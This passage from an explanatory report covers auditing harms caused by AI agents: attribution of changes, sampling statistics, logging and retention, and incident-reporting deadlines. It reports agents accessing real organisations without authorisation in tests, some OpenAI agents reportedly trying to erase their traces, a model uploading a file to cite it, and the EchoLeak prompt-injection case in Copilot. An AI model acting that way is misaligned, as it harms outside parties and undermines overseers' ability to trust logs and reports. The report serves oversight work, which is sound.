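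Some of the burden may build up over time. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. In He and colleagues' study, the extra speed from adopting Cursor disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity persisted. The two studies that compared agents' lines of code with human ones followed them for little more than a year at most. The average vulnerability in human-written code survives much longer, so a flaw that lasted as long would exist mostly outside the period these studies covered.

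### When people and several agents change the same system

All these comparisons depend on knowing whether an agent or a person wrote each change. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 accepted changes that their source had attributed to agents. An agent had done all the substantive work in 67.1%, an agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, a person had done all of it in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear.

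Errors in the other direction are harder to find, because a developer can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. Xia and Miller warn that hidden AI use in the human group may make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose agents' code has twice the fault rate of human code, but agents also wrote 30% of the code labeled as human. The human group's fault rate is then 1.3 times the true human rate, so agents' code appears to have a fault rate only 54% higher.

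Knowing who repaired the code doesn't establish who caused the problem. For 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the same agent made both the change and the fix. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* reports that people made 83.2% of later commits to AI-generated files. The figures measure different things, since most later commits add features or do something other than fix faults.

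Sometimes no single action is responsible. In another invented case, one agent gives an employee's account permission to add suppliers, and months later a second agent gives it permission to approve payments. Together, the permissions let the employee pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Withholding either permission would have prevented this, so if the company judges each action by what would have happened without it, it will attribute the whole harm to each agent and count it twice when it adds up their totals. The company should instead record the harm once, against the system as a whole, and link it to both actions.

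This requires a record of which person or agent made each change. *Agentic Much?* (2026) could not detect some agent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it argues that reliable documentation is a better solution than improved detection. An agent's operator can record the agent's name and version with every change, but can't easily add them years later.

### The baseline for a slow decline

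A company also has to choose a baseline for measuring gradual decline. Suppose its software becomes 2% more complex each month after it starts using a coding agent, and an alarm goes off when complexity is 5% above the previous month's level. The alarm will never go off, even though complexity will be 27% higher after a year. If the alarm compared each month with the level before the agent arrived, it would go off in the third month. Access reviews have the same weakness when reviewers look only at permissions added since the last review.

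Estimating the agent's effect requires a comparison group, however, because software tends to become more complex even without an agent. If similar systems without the agent grow more complex by 1.5% a month, they will be about 20% more complex after a year, and the agent's system will be only about 6% more complex than it would otherwise have been. An alarm can still use the level before the agent arrived to show that the system has become harder to maintain.

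Comparison groups that work without AI are becoming harder to find. The comparison projects in He and colleagues' study didn't visibly use Cursor, but their developers may have used other AI tools. The study therefore measured the effect of adding Cursor to current practice, not the difference between AI-assisted code and code written without AI. In a few years, a company that wants to compare departments may have none that work without agents.

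Most of the extra warnings seem to have come from writing more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for each project's size and how fast it was growing, Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. The adjusted results are useful evidence about the quality of Cursor's code, but the maintainers still have about 30% more warnings to deal with.

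## Auditing past actions, keeping logs and reporting deadlines

A company can pick some of its agent's past actions at random and have a reviewer investigate each one, whether or not a complaint, an alert or an error in the accounts has drawn attention to it. Such an audit can find harms that would otherwise never be discovered, which can't be estimated from discovery dates.

### No harm in 3,000 actions

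Suppose the invented company draws 3,000 of a month's 100,000 executed actions at random, and the reviewer finds no harm in any of them. The harm rate may still be above zero. If a share p of all actions is harmful, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains no harmful action is

(1 − p)^3000.

The chance of a clean sample falls to 5% when the harm rate p is 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit on the harm rate, provided the reviewer misses nothing. For a clean sample of n actions, the limit is roughly 3/n.

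The invented company's residual harm rate is 0.1%, so about one in 20 audits of 3,000 actions would find nothing. An audit that found three harms, the average number, would give a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. An audit of this size can rule out a high harm rate but can't measure a low one precisely. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01% would take a sample of 30,000 actions with no harms found. At ten minutes per action, that is 5,000 hours of work instead of 500.

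The company can save some effort by sampling only actions with no known harm. After a year it knows of 79 harms, and 21 more are hidden among the other 99,921 actions. If it audited 3,000 of those and found no harm, it would estimate at most about 100 hidden harms, and at most about 179 in total.

Auditing old actions is better than auditing last week's, because some harm takes time to begin. If an agent switched off a backup job, a reviewer who looks a week later will see the risk of losing data, and one who looks a year later can also see whether a disk failed.

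### Correcting for what the reviewer misses

If the reviewer recognises only a share s of harmful actions, the audit finds too few, and the company should divide the result by s. After a clean audit of n actions, the upper limit becomes

3/(n × s).

With s at 70%, 3,000 clean actions give a limit of 0.14% instead of 0.1%.

The company can estimate s by mixing known harmful actions into the reviewer's pile. If the reviewer catches 28 of 40, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from roughly 55% to 82%. With s at 55%, the limit on the harm rate would be 0.18%. The correction is probably still too small because planted harms, like planted software defects, are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

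The correction also fails for harms that leave no trace in the material the reviewer reads, because s is zero for them.

False alarms also matter when harm is rare. A reviewer who wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless actions as harmful will report about three false harms in a sample of 3,000, as many as the real ones. A second person should therefore investigate every reported harm in depth, which is practical because there are so few.

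### Sampling risky actions more heavily

Most of an agent's actions are routine, so a reviewer who checks a simple random sample spends most of their time on routine actions. Suppose that 5,000 of the company's 100,000 actions are payments, deletions or permission changes, and that these cause 90 of the 100 harms. A simple random sample of 3,000 actions would include only about 150 of these risky ones.

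The company could instead review 1,500 risky actions and 1,500 routine ones. Each harm found among the risky actions then counts as 5,000/1,500, or 3.3 harms, and each one found among the routine actions counts as 95,000/1,500, or 63. On average, the reviewer will find 27 of the 90 harms in the risky group, and multiplying by the weight gives 90 again. The standard error of the estimated total falls from 57 harms to 29. A simple random sample would need about 10,700 actions to reach the same standard error.

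Without the weights, the company would divide 27 harms by 3,000 actions and report a rate of 0.9%, nine times too high. But the weighted estimate is unstable. About 85% of the time, the reviewer will find no harm among the routine actions, and the estimated total will be around 90. If the reviewer finds one, the estimate rises to about 153.

If the review finds no harms in the 1,500 routine actions, there could still be up to 190 among the 95,000, although the true number is only 10. The company still has reason to keep reviewing some routine actions, because it judges risk by the harms it already knows about, and an unfamiliar kind of harm could easily fall in the routine group.

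### The rate in Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review found six affected runs in 141,006, one of the few counts of real harm with a published denominator. That is 4.3 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 9.3 if the runs were independent. They probably weren't, because four of the six attacked the same company. Its website had the same name as the fictional target in that test, so each run of the test could go wrong in the same way. If the three incidents are the independent events, the standard error of the count rises from about 2.4 runs to 4.2.

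Anthropic searched all of these runs, not just a sample, so the interval shows how much the count might vary in another set of similar tests. It doesn't account for break-ins the search missed.

The figure applies to cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had told the models to break into a target and ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A rate from such tests is very weak evidence about a customer's agent that files invoices. It is also a rate per run, and each run may contain hundreds of actions. The only harm it covers is unauthorised access to real organisations.

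The estimated rate of harm depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and the known total stayed at seven affected runs. That is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, even though the two rates count almost the same harm. Dividing the seven by July's 141,006 would also be wrong, because the seventh run came from transcripts that the July search had missed.

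Checking the search by hand would be hard. If people reread a random 3,000 of the runs the search had cleared and found nothing, there could still be about 140 affected runs among the rest. If the search had missed six runs, people would have to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. It would take much less work to plant known break-ins among the transcripts and check whether the search finds them.

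### What the log has to contain

An audit a year later depends on what the company recorded at the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a list of records for investigating incidents. It divides the causes of incidents into three groups, each of which needs different evidence: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how the agent handled a particular task.

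For the agent, they recommend keeping every input and output, including prompts, web pages it read, its written reasoning and its final actions. Each entry should have a time, a session identifier and the identity of the model or component that produced it. Developers should also log the changes in every new version. An auditor needs these records to trace a harm to the right version of the agent, and also needs the safeguard version to compare safeguards.

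To check an agent's permissions and outside effects, auditors need records of its tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how the agent got access to each tool, what it tried to do, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after use. For a purchase, that could include the contents of the shopping cart. Auditors would also need the bank's record to confirm whether the money left the account, because the agent's own log may show only that it sent a payment request.

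EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of missing evidence. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs, and telling which is right would require the activity logs and the model's written reasoning. Even then, the reasoning may mislead, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

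The agent must not be able to change the log. Some of OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to erase their traces, and an agent with administrator rights could delete an ordinary log file by accident. A company can send each entry to a separate system where the agent's credentials let it add records but not edit or remove them.

### How long to keep it

According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers similarly keep data for a default period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation.

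That works only for harms that people notice quickly. At the invented company, people discover 28% of the discoverable harms in the first month, so a 30-day rule would delete the records of the other 72% before anyone noticed those harms. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases. This suits late discoveries better because nobody has to notice the harm first.

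A company should ideally keep logs for longer than nearly all discovery delays. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of three months, nine months of logs would cover 95% of the discoverable harms. But under the log-normal curve that fitted the same early counts, a third of the harms would still be undiscovered after a year. A company that doesn't know its delays should therefore keep logs for longer than its early data suggest.

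There are also strong reasons not to keep every log. Logs contain private messages, customer records and sometimes passwords, and an attacker who breaks in can steal years of them at once. Anonymous user identifiers reduce the privacy risk, but the text of a prompt may still identify its author. Storage also costs money, and OpenAI's review alone involves about 50 petabytes.

As a compromise, a company can keep complete logs for all risky actions and a random 3% of routine ones. For the remaining actions, it would keep only basic details, such as the time, tool, version, permission and recipient. The company has to choose the 3% when the agent acts, before anyone knows the outcome. Those logs would support a random audit years later, at a small fraction of the cost of storing complete logs for every action. They would be much less useful for investigating a complaint about a routine action,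 because 97% of the time the company wouldn't have the full log. The basic details might still be enough to spot a duplicate payment, but not to tell whether the customer was entitled to the money.

### Dates in public incident records

Public records of AI incidents often lack even the date the harm began. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. Only 4,276 of them, or 48%, had a recorded start date. These incidents involve AI systems of every kind, not just agents.

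The date under which a database listed an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where both dates were known. The gap was 5 days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter. A victim may recognise the harm long before a journalist writes about it, so this gap is not the discovery delay. When only the year of a harm was known, Allmendinger and colleagues dated it to 1 January, which can lengthen the gap by up to 12 months.

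The six reports that OpenAI published in September show why the dates of occurrence and discovery both matter. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as covering behaviour observed in the last six months. But the earliest case dates from October 2025, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Both can be true if OpenAI was using the date it discovered each case.

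The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes that October case, in which a model that was supposed to cite public data uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists a very similar upload, involving a question about large lakes, that OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026. These seem likely to be the same case, though that isn't confirmed. If so, the discovery delay was 206 to 236 days. At least two of the other reports have the same discovery date, so a single search may have found several cases.

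### Deadlines that start with awareness

Several laws and voluntary rules now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, and a separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers misalignment, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

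| Rule | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| EU code of practice | The provider becomes aware | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
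| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer learns that an incident occurred | 72 hours | State authorities |
| OpenAI's framework | Not before someone flags the case | 6 business days, 12 if it needs a minor investigation, no fixed limit for larger ones | The public |

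The limits for the code of practice come from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and those for OpenAI's framework come from Gulf News. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations. The most serious cases may therefore have no deadline under this policy.

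All five clocks start only after someone has noticed a problem. The time from an action to the report is therefore

discovery delay + reporting time,

and a deadline limits only the reporting time. Suppose a 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare break-in from 12 August, when OpenAI had an internal record of it. The report would have been due on 27 August, 69 days after the break-in. An immediate report on 12 August would still have come 54 days after it. For Anthropic's January incident, which staff found after 182 to 242 days, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by only 12 days compared with a 15-day one.

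Such deadlines are still useful when a company knows about a harm and keeps quiet, as OpenAI did for at least 29 days in the Medicare case. CNA notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

But a reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of a harm can also discourage it from searching. If it audits its old logs, it may find incidents that it must report within days, and it can avoid those deadlines by not looking. Counting from the date of the action would be unfair, since nobody can report a harm they don't know about. A regulator could require regular audits of old actions and ask for the date of the action in every report, so that it can measure discovery delays across the industry.

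Many harms from agents would never reach a regulator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California law and the EU code, is mainly about severe harm, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It lists several ways OpenAI may detect incidents, including automated monitoring, user feedback, the press and reviews of activity, but its section on incidents sets no schedule for those reviews. The Next Web points out that the thousands of agent posts on the German wiki don't fit neatly into the EU code's categories.

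Outsiders can't count on companies' other disclosures to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them in their filings. Reports under Article 73 go to authorities, not the public, so they may not give researchers better data.

### What a harm report should state

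OpenAI says its six reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs. To estimate a rate, readers need a denominator and enough information to judge how complete the count is. The table shows a report the invented company could publish when its three most recent monthly cohorts are one, two and three months old. The audit result and the split between channels are also invented.

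| Figure | Invented company |
|---|---|
| Number of executed actions | 300,000 |
| Ages of the actions | 100,000 each at one, two and three months |
| Harms discovered to date | 113 |
| Rate within a fixed window | 23 per 100,000 within one month of the action |
| Discovery channels | 85 by log review, 28 by customers' complaints |
| Projected late discoveries | 127, with a range from 75 to 211 |
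| Random audit | No harm in 3,000 actions without known harm, by reviewers who caught 28 of 40 planted cases |

The projection assumes exponential delays with a mean of 3 months, and the range covers means from 2 to 4.5 months. The company should publish those assumptions and state that the range does not account for chance variation or a longer tail of delays. The audit adds an upper limit of about 430 undiscovered harms, including those that will be discovered later, if the reviewers recognise 70% of harmful actions. The company should also define an action and a harm in the report, and state which versions of the agent and its safeguards were running.

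The company should publish the table again for the same three cohorts a year later. If the delays average three months, it will then know of about 238 harms. A count of 300 would mean that the delay assumed in the first report was too short.
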